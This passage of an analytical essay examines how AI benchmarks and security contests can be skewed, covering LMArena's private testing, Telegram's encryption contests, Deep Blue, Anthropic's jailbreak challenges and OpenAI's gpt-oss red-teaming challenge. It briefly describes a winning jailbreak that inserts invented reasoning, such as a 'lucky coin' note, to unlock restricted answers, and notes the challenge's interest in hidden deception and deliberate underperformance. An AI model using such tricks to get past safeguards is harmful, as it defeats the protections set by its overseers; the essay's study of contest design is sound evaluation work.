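- **The 112% gain.** ArenaHard is a fixed test with an AI judge and no human votes, so the result does not carry over to Chatbot Arena. This is a reasonable objection to the exact figure. ArenaHard's rankings do follow the site's closely, however, so some advantage is likely.

LMArena accepted two other criticisms and agreed to mark retired models clearly. It also agreed that if a developer had tested more than ten versions in parallel, it would label the model's score provisional until the model had 2,000 fresh votes after release. It refused to publish the scores of unreleased models, saying that this "makes no sense", according to TechCrunch.

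### The current rules

Arena's current policy, in *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, openly allows developers to test multiple versions before release. A score that includes votes from private testing is now preliminary until the released model has "enough fresh votes", a vaguer standard than the 2,000 votes LMArena had promised. The policy does not specify whether the older votes are then removed from the rating.

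Arena will also rank a model shortly before its release if the developer confirms in writing that the public version will be identical. If the two differ, Arena removes the score until it can test the public version. This rule addresses the Maverick problem.

Developers can still withdraw an unreleased model partway through a test, and Arena still gives them the results privately. Arena says it cannot stop testing a public model once it has started, and it publishes the score. An earlier version of the policy, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), said the developer of a public model could choose a system prompt for it, but the current version omits that sentence. A prompt written to please voters could have some of the same effect as Meta's customization, so it would be useful to know whether the practice has ended.

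Arena has kept a public log, the *Leaderboard Changelog*, since July 2025. Its entries for the summer and autumn of 2026 cover new public models and changes of method, with explanations of the larger changes, but not private tests. They show when a model joined the leaderboard but not how many unreleased versions its developer had tried.

### Who owns and pays Arena

Arena has become a large business. LMArena (2026) announced in January that it had raised $150 million at a valuation of $1.7 billion, in a round led by Felicis and the University of California's investment arm. In October it raised another $200 million at a valuation of $3.1 billion, according to *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026). Lightspeed Venture Partners and Khosla Ventures led that round. Both had earlier invested in companies whose models Arena ranks, Lightspeed in Anthropic and Khosla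 in OpenAI.

LMArena's revenue comes from AI Evaluations, a service launched in September 2025 that sells detailed analyses of visitors' feedback to AI developers and other businesses. The Next Web (2026) reported that the service was bringing in $100 million a year by June 2026, up from $30 million in December. Its customers include OpenAI, Google, xAI and Microsoft, according to *AI Evaluation Startup LMArena Valued at $1.7 Billion in New Funding Round* (Roof and Drew).

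IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026), a Chinese news report, quotes Arena's statement in its October funding announcement that the world needs a neutral third party to test AI in real use, and that it was starting to take on this role. But Arena earns money from the companies it ranks, and customers pay according to how much they use the service. If private tests are part of what they buy, a strict limit on tests would reduce Arena's revenue. Arena discloses on its website that it sells evaluations to model developers, so the conflict of interest is known. None of the evidence in the 2025 dispute shows that Arena altered a vote or a rating for a customer.

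### Remedies and who can check them

Singh and colleagues want Arena to publish every score permanently, including those of private versions, and to limit how many versions each company can test. They also want it to sample models more fairly, treat open and proprietary models equally when retiring them, and list every model it has removed. The most useful addition against selective publication would be a register of every entry, which Arena would fill in before collecting any votes. Medical researchers register clinical trials for the same reason, so that a company cannot run ten trials of a drug and report only the one that worked.

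Each line of the register would contain a codename, a starting date and a salted hash of the developer's name and the model's version. Arena would reveal the name, version and salt after the model's release, or after a year if it is not released. The register would then show how many attempts preceded a published score, so it would also guard against grinding.

Visitors could check that the register is complete by comparing it with the codenames that the site reveals after each vote. If Arena left out a version that appears in one battle in 1,000, volunteers who together recorded 5,800 battles, the number that the researchers collected in 2025, would have about a 0.3% chance (0.999^5800) of missing it. But visitors could not easily tell whether Arena had run two versions under one codename. They would also have to trust Arena to record the right developer, since asking a model who made it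 is unreliable.

A ban on withdrawing scores is easy to check once a register exists, because every entry must eventually have a score. Checking that the scores are correct is harder, because Arena has published the software that calculates the ratings but only a fraction of the votes. Companies may also prefer not to test at all if a weak prototype will embarrass them later. Willison suggests adding a footnote to each leading model with the number of versions its developer tested and their scores. Readers could estimate the excess from the number alone, using the table above.

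Giving every company the same limit would make the contest fairer, but it wouldn't remove the advantage of testing several versions. With three versions each, the expected excess after 1,000 votes falls from 22 points to 9. The researchers give the example of a maximum of three versions at a time, but a company could then test three a month and reach 27 in nine months. The limit should therefore apply to each release, as they recommend elsewhere in the paper. Outsiders can't verify any such limit without the register.

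Retesting the chosen version is the simplest way to correct for luck. Arena can do this alone, without companies having to reveal their prototypes. The rating should use only votes cast after the release. Arena showed that it can do this in July 2026, when it recalculated the scores of Claude Fable 5 on four leaderboards using only votes from 1 July onwards. Arena gave no reason for that change in its log. If Arena released all the votes with their dates, anyone could repeat the calculation.

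For the retest, Arena should also get the model through the same public service that customers use, or download the released weights, so that a company can't supply a special version again. Anybody could download the released Maverick model and compare its answers with those in the published battles. With a closed model, outsiders would have to compare its answers on Arena with those from the public service, using the statistical tests that can expose a swapped model.

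None of these measures stops a company from running trials elsewhere, as OpenAI could have done with its copy of the FrontierMath answers. A company can pay its own panel to compare 27 versions and enter only the winner. Luck in the panel's comparison won't raise the winner's score on Chatbot Arena, because the panel's errors are independent of the visitors' votes. But if the panel shares the visitors' tastes, the company can still choose the version that pleases visitors most, and the register will list only that one entry.

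## Contests in which the host's own system is on trial

The terms of a contest can decide its result even if nobody cheats during play. A company that offers $10,000 for its chatbot's secret phrase might allow each person ten messages of at most 200 characters, close the contest after a weekend, and count a win only if the chatbot writes out the whole phrase exactly. Each limit has an honest purpose, such as controlling costs or avoiding arguments over near misses, but together they might protect even a weak chatbot. The contest would then provide little evidence of how secure the product is, even if the company sealed its prompt, ran the chatbot in an enclave and paid an outsider to hold the prize.

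### Schneier's argument against cracking contests

Cryptographers debated such contests long before chatbots existed. In his security newsletter *Crypto-Gram*, Schneier (1998) discussed companies that offered a prize to anyone who could break their product and then treated an unclaimed prize as proof of its strength. He gave three reasons why these contests rarely produce useful data.

His first reason is that the terms are usually unfair. Cryptographers normally assume that an attacker knows everything about a system except the key, and count any weakness as a result, even one with no practical use yet. Many contests keep the design secret and accept only a complete break. In the mid-1980s, the designers of the FEAL cipher published an encrypted file and offered a prize to the first person who recovered the text. Nobody won, but cryptographers have since broken FEAL in several ways.

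Schneier also objects that nobody controls the analysis. Ten people who each spend 100 hours on a contest may all try the same things, and they may not be competent. He adds that the prizes are too small to attract experts. At $125 an hour, which he considered a conservative rate, $10,000 pays for two weeks of work, and an analyst may find nothing, lose to a faster rival or never get paid.

A reply on the cypherpunks mailing list, *Re* (1998), adds that a contestant who breaks the system may keep quiet, because the break could be worth far more once the product is on sale.

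Schneier made exceptions for a few contests, including one of his own. He and his colleagues had published the full design of their cipher, Twofish, and offered $10,000 for the best critical analysis of it, without defining in advance what would win. In general, he trusted systems that experts had studied for years. That standard is hard to apply to an AI model because its developer may replace it within months, so a short contest may be among the best evidence available.

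### Telegram's encryption contests

In December 2013 the messaging company Telegram offered $200,000 in bitcoin to anyone who could decrypt its users' messages. The Next Web (2013) reported that the company's backer, Pavel Durov, would fund the prize. Every day a user called Paul sent a message containing a secret email address to a user called Nick, and Telegram published Paul's encrypted traffic as it happened. To win, a contestant had to find the address and email it an explanation of the attack. Telegram promised to release the keys at the end so that people could check that the address had been in the messages.

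According to Telegram's *Security Contest Winter 2013-2014 FAQ*, the contest would either reveal a flaw or provide "indirect evidence" that decrypting the traffic was hard. Contestants had the source code of the app and a description of the encryption, which met one of Schneier's objections. They could send altered data to Telegram's server, but they could not take over the server or change messages in transit between Paul and Nick. Telegram said it would provide tools for more complicated attacks if nobody had won by March 2014.

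Moxie Marlinspike, a cryptographer who was developing a rival messaging app, replied by designing a deliberately bad encryption scheme and inviting Telegram's developers to break it on the terms they had set for everyone else. The scheme used a random number generator that people suspected the US National Security Agency of having sabotaged, an obsolete hash function, and a public key that the recipient sent without any proof of whose it was. Anyone able to intercept and replace that key could have read the message, but a contestant with only a recording of the exchange could not replace it, and in 2013 nobody had publicly factored a key as long as the one he chose.

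He argued that if a scheme this bad could survive the contest, Telegram's survival would prove little. His demonstration may also have been flawed, because the scheme combined the message with a key only 16 characters long. If the message was longer and the key had to repeat, patterns in ordinary English could have revealed the text even under Telegram's terms.

Telegram's own protocol soon provided a better example. Within days of the launch, a user of the Russian site Habrahabr found a weakness in secret chats, the app's most private mode. Telegram paid $100,000 for the discovery, although its *Crowdsourcing a More Secure Future* (2013) acknowledged that it would not have helped the user win the contest.

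Valsorda's *The Most Backdoor-Looking Bug I've Ever Seen* explains how a flaw in Telegram's secret chats could have let the server read messages without being detected. The two phones in a chat agreed on an encryption key by exchanging numbers through Telegram's server. A dishonest server could have agreed on a different key with each phone and read everything as it passed the messages along. Users were supposed to detect this by comparing a picture that each phone drew from its key. But the protocol also mixed a number from the server into each key, and the server could choose these numbers so that both phones ended up with the same key, which the server would know, and therefore the same picture.

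Telegram said the extra number was there to protect phones with poor random number generators, and that the danger was theoretical because it had always controlled its own servers. Valsorda rejects the first explanation on technical grounds but allows that the flaw may have been an honest mistake. The second explanation fails because secret chats are meant to keep messages private from whoever runs the server. The contest could not have exposed the flaw, since contestants did not control the server. But it may well have drawn the user's attention to the protocol, and Telegram deserves credit for paying for a discovery that its rules did not cover.

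The contest ended without a winner. In November 2014, Telegram announced another, with a $300,000 prize and much broader terms (Telegram, 2014). Contestants now acted as the server. Through an automated account in the app, they could start any number of secret chats between Paul and Nick, pass on or alter messages, and insert text for either user to encrypt. Telegram's detailed rules guaranteed that at least one of the first ten messages in each chat would contain the secret address. Telegram also offered $100,000 to anyone who got a forged message accepted.

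Nobody won this contest either. Telegram's *Crypto Contest Ends* (2015) announced a new command that returned the key for any chat, so contestants could decrypt the sessions they had saved and check that the address was in them. This was good evidence that the task had been real. Telegram also defended contests in general, arguing that prizes give outsiders a reason to do the scrutiny that open code makes possible.

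That spring, Jakobsen and Orlandi, two researchers at Aarhus University, audited the app. They reported in *On the CCA (in)security of MTProto* that anyone could turn one of Telegram's encrypted messages into a different encrypted message that decrypted to the same text. A scheme that allows this fails a standard definition of security. They stressed that the attack was theoretical and that they saw no way to use it to read messages. It would probably not have won the $100,000 prize, because the rules required a text that the account had never encrypted in that chat. Cryptographers treat such a weakness as a warning that worse ones may exist, but the contest offered no prize for finding one. Telegram introduced a version that met the definition in December 2017.

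### Deep Blue and Kasparov

IBM was both host and competitor in the best-known contest between a person and a computer. It built Deep Blue, staged the computer's match against the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in New York in May 1997, put up the prize money and kept the computer's logs. Deep Blue won by 3½ points to 2½. IBM's *Deep Blue* describes the machine as the first computer to beat a reigning champion in a match under standard tournament conditions.

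Some of the terms favoured IBM. Its team could study Kasparov's published games, but he had seen almost none of Deep Blue's recent ones. The rules also let the team adjust the program between games, and a six-game match gave Kasparov little time to learn how it played. He had accepted these terms, and IBM broke no rules by using them.

Kasparov's suspicion centred on the second game, on 4 May. On move 36, Deep Blue exchanged pawns instead of making a queen move that would have won pawns. It then made a quiet bishop move that left him almost no way to counterattack. Computers of the time usually took material when they could, and Kasparov thought the moves looked like those of a strong human player. He resigned, and analysts afterwards found a line that appeared to save the game. This made him more suspicious, because a machine that had played so subtly had apparently overlooked a fairly simple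 draw.

*Deep Blue Defeats Kasparov in Game 2*, a news report from the time, records that when asked whether he was accusing IBM of cheating, Kasparov answered that parts of the match were "well beyond my understanding". He added that there was probably no way to prove which moves were Deep Blue's own. Chung-Jen Tan, who led the IBM team, said the computer had received no human help during the games.

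The large audience could not settle whether a person had chosen any of Deep Blue's moves. *Kasparov versus Deep Blue* reports that IBM accredited more than 300 journalists, and that commentators compared the moves with the analysis of Fritz, a leading chess program. But Fritz's assessment of the first game differed greatly from the experts' and reportedly from Deep Blue's. Strong programs often disagreed, so a difference between Deep Blue's move and Fritz's was poor evidence of human intervention.

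Kasparov asked for the logs, especially those of the second game. IBM refused to provide them during the match, when they would also have helped him prepare, but eventually agreed to place a copy with a neutral party and later published them on the internet. The logs show an ordinary explanation for the move that troubled Kasparov most. The program at first preferred the queen move, but lowered its estimate of that move as it searched further ahead and switched to the pawn exchange.

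Because IBM had kept the logs all along, a sceptic could still suspect that somebody had edited them. IBM could have prevented this by publishing a salted hash of each log as soon as the game ended, which would have revealed nothing about the program to Kasparov. A hash would not have ruled out a person feeding in a move while the computer was writing the log. IBM would have needed a neutral observer beside the machine and its operators to rule that out.

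Two later accounts by members of the IBM team show how easily innocent events can look like rigging. Murray Campbell, one of Deep Blue's designers, said that a bug made the program pick a strange move more or less at random near the end of the first game. The statistician Nate Silver has suggested that Kasparov mistook the move for a sign of very deep calculation and played the second game with too much respect for the machine. Miguel Illescas, a grandmaster who helped IBM, said the team added a knight sacrifice to the program's opening library on the morning of the last game. Kasparov allowed it the same day and lost in 19 moves. The rules permitted such preparation, and the coincidence does not show that anyone had leaked his plans.

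In his 2017 book *Deep Thinking*, Kasparov wrote that after twenty years and a new analysis of the games, he no longer believed that Deep Blue had cheated. He still strongly criticized IBM's treatment of him and its determination to win. No evidence of human intervention has emerged, but IBM could have avoided most of the suspicion by arranging custody of the logs before the first game.

### Anthropic's jailbreak challenges

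In 2024 Anthropic invited outsiders to attack a prototype safeguard for its Claude models. The safeguard consisted of classifiers, smaller models that screen what users ask and what Claude answers. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more over two months trying to get past it. They had a list of ten forbidden questions, and Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single technique that produced detailed answers to all ten, but nobody found one.

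This definition disappointed Willison (2025), because a technique that worked on only some of the questions would still have revealed worrying gaps. Someone who got nine detailed answers would have counted as a failure. The definition has a reasonable basis, since building a weapon takes many steps and an attacker would need help with most of them. But "no universal jailbreak" is a much narrower result than "no jailbreak", and readers can easily confuse the two.

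The prototype also had an advantage that no product could keep, since it refused too many harmless requests and needed a lot of computing power. Anthropic then built a more practical version and tested it on 10,000 computer-generated attacks. These succeeded 86% of the time against Claude without the classifiers and 4.4% of the time with them. The new version raised the refusal rate for users' ordinary requests by 0.38 percentage points, which was not statistically significant, and needed 23.7% more computing power.

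From 3 to 10 February 2025, Anthropic let the public attack a model guarded by classifiers in an online demo with eight levels, each a question about chemical weapons. It reports 339 participants, more than 300,000 chats and about 3,700 hours of attempts. Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days, but four entrants did in the last two. Anthropic judged that one had a universal jailbreak and another a borderline case.

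A fault in the demo's interface let some players advance to later levels without breaking the earlier ones. Anthropic did not mention this fault in its published results, although it discussed errors by the automated grader in some detail. The grader was a Claude model that compared each answer with one from an unguarded model. It refused to grade about 1% of submissions overall and 10% of those for the fourth question. Anthropic found that running the grader again would have changed the outcome of 0.26% of all submissions. Most of the affected players resubmitted their answers, and Anthropic regraded the work of two who had stopped one level short.

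The demo opened without a prize. On its third day, Anthropic offered $10,000 to the first person to pass every level and $20,000 to the first to do so with a universal jailbreak. Different entrants won the two prizes, and Anthropic chose to pay two others who had not qualified. HackerOne's *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* also gives the total as $55,000, so the extra payments came to $25,000. At Schneier's 1998 rate, 3,700 hours of expert time would have cost $462,500. His argument that small prizes don't attract effort fits this case badly, though the figures don't show how many of those hours came from experts.

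The number of winners depended heavily on the definition of success. Anthropic's chart shows that 339 people passed the first level, which is also the number of participants it reports. If one accepted answer had been enough, the demo would have had 339 winners. Requiring accepted answers to all eight questions left four, and requiring a single technique for all eight left one. The first question was about safety precautions, so answering it may not have been very dangerous, but the company could have defended any of the three definitions.

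Some terms made the demo easier than a real attack. The grader immediately told players whether an answer was good enough, whereas a criminal would have to test it in a laboratory. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged throughout, though in real use it could have updated them after noticing a successful attack. This was the right choice for a contest, because everyone attacked the same system.

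### OpenAI's search for new flaws

In August 2025, OpenAI offered $500,000 in prizes for finding flaws in two of its models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b. It had released the weights of both, so contestants could run their own copies. OpenAI therefore lacked a host's usual powers to limit the number of attempts, slow contestants down or quietly swap the model for a stronger one.

OpenAI kept control of what counted as success. *What OpenAI's Latest Red-Teaming Challenge Reveals About the Evolution of AI 'Safety'* (Weedon, 2025) reports that entries had to describe vulnerabilities nobody had identified before, but that it was unclear which ones OpenAI already knew about. So contestants could not tell in advance whether a discovery would count. OpenAI could have met this objection by committing to its list of known flaws before the launch.

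Weedon, who has led red-teaming work at technology companies, also criticises the choice of subjects. The challenge asked for problems such as hidden deception and models that deliberately underperform in tests, and put less emphasis on harms people already report, such as misinformation or unhealthy attachment to chatbots. She wanted OpenAI to explain which findings it would act on and why. These are fair criticisms of the challenge as a guide to the models' overall safety, but they matter less if OpenAI presents it only as a search for new kinds of flaw. Such an open-ended search is closer to Schneier's Twofish prize than to Telegram's contests.

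### What failed attempts prove

Suppose that each attempt on a system has the same chance p of success and that the attempts are independent. The chance that n attempts all fail is (1 − p)^n. To find the largest p that is still reasonably compatible with n failures, set this chance to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

After n trials with no successes, one can be 95% confident that the success rate p is below about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. The bound comes from solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05. For small p, (1 − p)^n is close to e^(−pn), so pn is about −ln 0.05, or 3.0.

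The result depends on what counts as an attempt. If each of the 183 people in Anthropic's 2024 challenge made one long attempt, the rule of three gives a success rate of at most about 1.6% per person. If each of the 3,000 hours counts as one attempt, the limit is one success per 1,000 hours. Counting individual messages would give a much lower and more impressive limit, but messages are the least independent unit because people send variations on one idea and copy each other's tricks. If 6,000 messages contain only 100 different ideas, the limit is closer to 3% per idea than to 0.05% per message.

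Even the more cautious figures are compatible with a system that people can break. The 2025 demo produced one universal jailbreak in about 3,700 hours. If such breaks occur at random at that rate, the chance of seeing none in 3,000 hours is about 44%, since e^(−3,000/3,700) = 0.44. One success is a weak basis for estimating a rate, and the two challenges used different systems and questions. Still, the clean result in 2024 is quite compatible with a safeguard no stronger than the one broken in 2025. The 2025 demo would also have ended with its system unbroken if Anthropic had planned it for five days instead of seven.

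The rule also describes the average contestant, while security depends on the best attacker. A jailbreak that one person in 1,000 can find is enough to defeat a safeguard if that person publishes it.

Most importantly, the limit covers only attempts like those in the contest. A million failed attempts by people who could only watch Telegram's traffic would be no evidence of what its server could do. No calculation can extend the result to attacks that the rules excluded, or to attackers with more time, more money or a reason to keep a successful attack secret.

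### Disclosures that make a result credible

The most informative addition to such a contest is a control, a version of the system with a known weakness that contestants attack on the same terms. If they can't break the control, the contest is too hard to show whether the real system is secure. Marlinspike made this argument using an invented scheme. Telegram's original protocol was an accidental control, since it contained a serious flaw that the first contest could not have detected.

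A host can randomly assign contestants to the real system or the control without telling them which they have, and pay the same prize for breaking either. Suppose 100 people attack each version, five break the control and nobody breaks the real system. If the two were equally strong, all five successes would be against the control only about 3% of the time. Anthropic's comparison of 86% with 4.4% used the same idea, but with computer-generated attacks, which may be weaker than those of a determined person. The host should let outsiders choose the control's weakness, because an obvious hole would make any contest look demanding.

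Outside review of the terms costs much less. Before the launch, the host can ask a few independent experts to name serious flaws that the contest could miss, and publish their answers with the rules. A competent reviewer would have told Telegram in 2013 that its contest did not cover a dishonest server. The host need not accept every suggestion, but it can't later advertise that the result covers attacks the reviewers listed as excluded.

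Outsiders can use full logs to estimate how many different ideas contestants tried and how skilled they were, and to check whether the judge missed a win. They can't do this from the total number of messages alone. If publishing successful attacks would be dangerous, the host can delay releasing the logs or give them to an outside reviewer, but it should still commit to them cryptographically as it records them.

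The host should also announce every contest before it starts and publish every result. Anthropic reported both the challenge that nobody won and the demo that four entrants beat. If a system has a 44% chance of surviving each contest unbroken, a company that runs three without announcing them has about an 83% chance of getting at least one success to advertise.

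## Judging entries and paying prizes

A host that has run a competition honestly can still reject a winning entry or refuse to pay once play ends. Both are hardest to do when a machine can check the result.

### Results that a machine can check

In a capture-the-flag game, the platform only has to compare two strings. If the goal is to make an AI agent transfer money, the record of the transfer shows whether it happened. A host can automate the ranking too. Microsoft ranked the teams in its prompt-injection contest by a published formula that gave more points for harder levels. It broke ties in the top four places by the average time at which each team first solved its levels. Anyone with the complete log can repeat the calculation.

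People have to decide whether a chatbot's answer was harmful or whether a flaw is new. A mathematical proof may also need human judges, but if it is written in a formal language such as Lean, a program can check every step and list the axioms used. *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (2026) divides a journal referee's work into five functions, of which a proof checker performs one and part of a second. People must still agree that the formal statement matches the original problem and decide who deserves the credit.

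The Clay Mathematics Institute now faces that last question. It has long offered $1 million for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and the company's model Claude produced a proof in Lean, which passed checking in under 48 hours. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *Math*, the institute's president, Martin Bridson, told the BBC that the prize rules predate AI and that the institute had not yet decided who gets the money.

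When a result needs judgement, a host can use several judges to reduce mistakes. Under the terms of GSMA's *Gen AI Red Team Challenge*, a contest run by the trade association of mobile phone operators, three randomly assigned judges review each attempt, and two must approve it. If each judge is wrong 10% of the time, independently of the others, the majority is wrong 2.8% of the time (3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³).

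But the same terms let GSMA replace judges and "amend the judging criteria in its own discretion at any time without notice". Its decision is final and not open to discussion. Nothing suggests that GSMA has used these powers to favour anyone, but a contestant who lost because the criteria changed could not complain that GSMA had broken the rules.

### How First Proof ran its second batch

First Proof's mathematicians had to judge long proofs written in ordinary prose. In the first batch, nobody formally graded the answers, and outsiders couldn't tell how much of the work the AI systems had done without human help. The organizers therefore set up a non-profit, the First Proof Foundation, and took over the testing and grading for the second batch, which ran from March to June 2026.

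Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues collected ten new problems for *First Proof Second Batch* (2026). Each contributor supplied an unpublished proof of at most eight pages, which another expert checked. Contributors agreed not to take any job or consulting work with an AI company from March to September.

The organizers first tried the candidate problems on models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, through a service that retained no data. They dropped two candidates that turned out to be close to published results. None of the models solved any of the final ten. As with Humanity's Last Exam, this screening could disadvantage the models tested, and one of these, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, later powered an entry in the contest. The effect was probably small, because the organizers dropped only two problems.

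The four systems that took part were OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and three harnesses from academic teams at UCLA, at Princeton, and at ETH Zurich and Aarhus University. A harness is software that calls a model many times and checks its work. The rules admitted only models that the public could use. Castelvecchi (2026) reports in *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test* that this ruled out Google's Aletheia and the full version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos. The results therefore describe tools that mathematicians could buy, but not the best systems inside the companies.

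First Proof started a fresh cloud machine for each system, copied in the team's code and the ten problems, and let the system run for up to 24 hours with no further input. It then collected the answers and logs and shut the machine down. This prevented the teams from coaching their systems as OpenAI's staff had during the first batch.

Abouzaid and colleagues call the systems' autonomy "near-guaranteed", and they are right not to claim more. The cloud machines ran only the harnesses, while the models ran on their developers' servers, and the teams supplied the access keys. A developer could in principle have recognised the requests and sent them to a stronger system. Nothing suggests that this happened, and a developer would have had to arrange it secretly in advance.

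### Blind grading and its limits

The contest produced 39 solutions to grade. The organizers labelled them with random animal names, such as Ocelot and Badger, so that the referees wouldn't know which system had written which. They recruited 30 referees from people the problems' contributors had suggested, and gathered them at Harvard for two days in June. Two or three referees graded each solution as essentially flawless, needing minor revisions, needing major revisions, or rejected. The organizers, acting as editors, turned the referees' recommendations into one verdict for each solution. Solutions judged essentially flawless or needing minor revisions passed.

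| System | Essentially flawless | Minor revisions | Major revisions | Rejected | Cost of the run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil (ETH Zurich and Aarhus) | 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 | $3,186 |
| UCLA harness | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 | $4,799 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 | $117 |
| Princeton harness | 0 | 1 | 0 | 9 | $1,014 |

Seven of the ten problems received at least one passing solution. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey, notes that this combines the results of four systems and that no single system scored 70%. The survey discloses that nine of its authors had a conflict of interest because they had worked on the UCLA harness.

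The total also depends on where the pass mark lies. The systems would have solved three problems if only essentially flawless solutions had counted, and nine if major revisions had been acceptable. When some referees asked how to tell minor revisions from major ones, the editors told them to choose minor if they were so sure an expert could fix the error that nobody would need to check the correction. The editors also said that a correct and comprehensible proof should not be rated below minor revisions because of poor citations. As a result, three solutions to the second problem passed although they closely followed a published paper by the problem's contributor, which two of them did not cite.

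So the editors, who knew which system had written each solution, were explaining the standard during grading. The explanation applied to every entry and the organizers published it, so it isn't evidence of favouritism. On 10 June they also published the solutions, logs, referee reports and reasons for each verdict, so anyone can look for verdicts that differ from the referees' recommendations. In a contest with prize money, it would be better to settle the boundaries of the standard before anyone sees an entry.

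ProofCouncil produced no answer to the sixth problem because OpenAI's servers repeatedly returned errors and the harness ran out of time. ChatGPT's answer to that problem came from a separate retry, and it passed. Abouzaid and colleagues think ProofCouncil would plausibly have passed too. There may have been a good technical reason to retry only ChatGPT, but the retry went to OpenAI, whose servers had failed its rival. A published rule on retries would have removed any doubt about fairness.

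The anonymity was also imperfect. One referee complained that a solution to the second problem cited other papers but not "mine", and the obvious missing paper was the contributor's. The contributor therefore seems to have helped grade answers to his own problem. He had a reason to resent solutions that borrowed from him without credit, but the solution still passed.

### Donations from the companies under test

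The First Proof Foundation asked for donations from companies whose systems it was considering for the test. It received money from OpenAI and Anthropic, and a grant from Google.org was pending. According to Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*, Anthropic donated without entering a model, so its donation was not simply an entry fee.

The donors attached no conditions, but the foundation limited the money to creating problems and assessing solutions, including modest research funding for each referee. It could not be used to pay the editors or directors. The referees could therefore benefit from company money without knowing which system they were grading, while the editors knew the systems but got none of the money. This division is sensible, but editors who want the project to continue may still have a motive to favor the donors, because they may need their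 support next year. The contributors' promise to avoid work for AI companies is stricter than anything Abouzaid and colleagues describe for referees.

Referees with no financial link to AI companies may become harder to find. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Pledges $5 Million for Mathematicians Reviewing AI Research* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and the Simons Foundation announced a $15 million effort in October 2026 to fund mathematicians who evaluate AI-produced research. These evaluations are needed, since OpenAI's collection already listed 719 manuscripts. But a contest host should ask referees about such grants and not let them judge entries from companies that fund them.

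### The third batch

First Proof tested five systems in early October 2026 and published the results on 14 October. This time Anthropic entered as well as OpenAI, and both had donated to First Proof. First Proof (2026) reports that it used their donations only for scientific and outreach activities, and that its other funders included Google.org and DARPA, a research agency of the US Defense Department. Thirty reviewers graded the anonymized solutions. They scored correctness, exposition and credit to earlier work separately, so a correct proof with poor citations no longer had to get the same grade as one with a small error.

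ProofCouncil solved nine problems, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved seven. MerLean, another academic team's harness, solved four, Anthropic's Siege solved three, and Humanize, which used a model with downloadable weights, solved none. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports these results and notes that at least three of the systems could search the web.

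The correctness scores ran from −1 to 1, and unanswered problems scored zero. First Proof introduced negative scores to discourage wrong proofs, which take experts hours to check. Siege left five problems unanswered. If every correct answer had scored exactly 1 and every wrong one −1, Siege would have totaled 1 and MerLean −2, so Siege would have ranked above MerLean despite solving fewer problems. A host that waited until it had seen the scores to choose between ranking by total score and ranking by problems solved could pick the winner, so the rules should name the method in advance.

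First Proof says that ProofCouncil and OpenAI's model each solved two more problems than in the second batch. OpenAI's model went from five to seven, but ProofCouncil went from six to nine, which is a rise of three unless First Proof credits it with the answer lost to the server errors. *From Solvers to Research* cautions against combining the two batches into a single success rate, because the problems and the scoring changed.

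Human refereeing on this scale is expensive, and hosts will want to use AI graders instead. The organizers of the Ramanujan contest tried both. Sorani and colleagues released the human verdict on each submission alongside those of three AI models, with and without their evaluation software. They also released verdicts they had not analysed from a fourth model, Opus 5, so readers can test whether another grader would have changed the results. They shuffled the entries so nobody could match a verdict to a name on the contest's public list. This protects contestants from embarrassment but makes it harder for outsiders to check a complaint about a particular person's entry.

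### When the host says it already knew

If a contest pays only for new flaws, the host can reject a good entry by claiming that it already knew about the flaw. Companies that run bug bounties, which are standing offers to pay for reports of security flaws, have dealt with this problem for years. They normally pay only the first person to report a flaw, and many pay nothing for one that their own staff already found. Two reports usually count as duplicates if they have the same cause, so that one repair would fix both. The rule is reasonable because it keeps a company from paying repeatedly for the same discovery. Some companies show the second reporter part of the first report with its date, but at others the reporter has to take the company's word that the flaw was already known.

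OpenAI faced the same difficulty in its gpt-oss challenge of August 2025, held on the contest site Kaggle. Weedon says the challenge covered both gpt-oss models, but the rules in *Red‑Teaming Challenge* (2025) concern only the smaller one, gpt-oss-20b. Each team could submit up to five flaws. The judges scored each flaw from 0 to 10 for severity, breadth of harm, novelty, reproducibility and insight into method. They also scored the clarity of the team's report. Ten winners would receive $50,000 each.

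A "straight duplicate of known vulnerability" scored 0 for novelty, a simple variation 1, and a substantially new route 5. The rules did not specify whether a flaw had to be known to the public or only to OpenAI to count as a duplicate. If judges simply added the five scores, a team whose flaw scored 5 on everything would have 25 points, or 20 if OpenAI said it already knew. *Safety evaluation competition on OpenAI gpt-oss concluded*, by the prize-winner ndurner, reports more than 600 submissions, so five points could easily decide who got the money.

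Three of the seven judges worked for OpenAI. The other four, who included researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, Apollo Research and Anthropic, could outvote them but could not check a claim about what OpenAI knew internally. The schedule allowed only 16 days for judging. Even if only one judge read each submission, every judge would have had about 86 to read.

The contest drew over 5,900 participants, according to MCML's *Top 20 in OpenAI’s Red-Teaming Challenge* (2025). Holistic AI, which sells AI governance software, was one of the ten winners. ndurner's favourite entry, by Charles Ye and a colleague, got past the model's rules by adding invented reasoning to a request, such as a note that a user with a lucky coin may receive restricted information. The same trick worked on another OpenAI model, o4-mini. No participant appears to have publicly accused OpenAI of falsely claiming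 prior knowledge, but a team that scored 0 for novelty would have had little way to check such a claim.

Contestants could at least settle priority among themselves. They saved their findings as private files on Kaggle, and the time of the last edit determined who came first. The host can date its own knowledge by committing to its known flaws in a Merkle tree before the contest. To settle disputes, the rules should add the following:

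1. Each record in the tree includes the prompts that trigger the flaw, the model version and the replies.
2. The host publishes the number of records along with the root.
3. If the host rejects an entry as already known, it must open the matching record within a fixed time, such as a week.
4. An outside judge runs the prompts in that record and decides whether it describes the same flaw as the entry.
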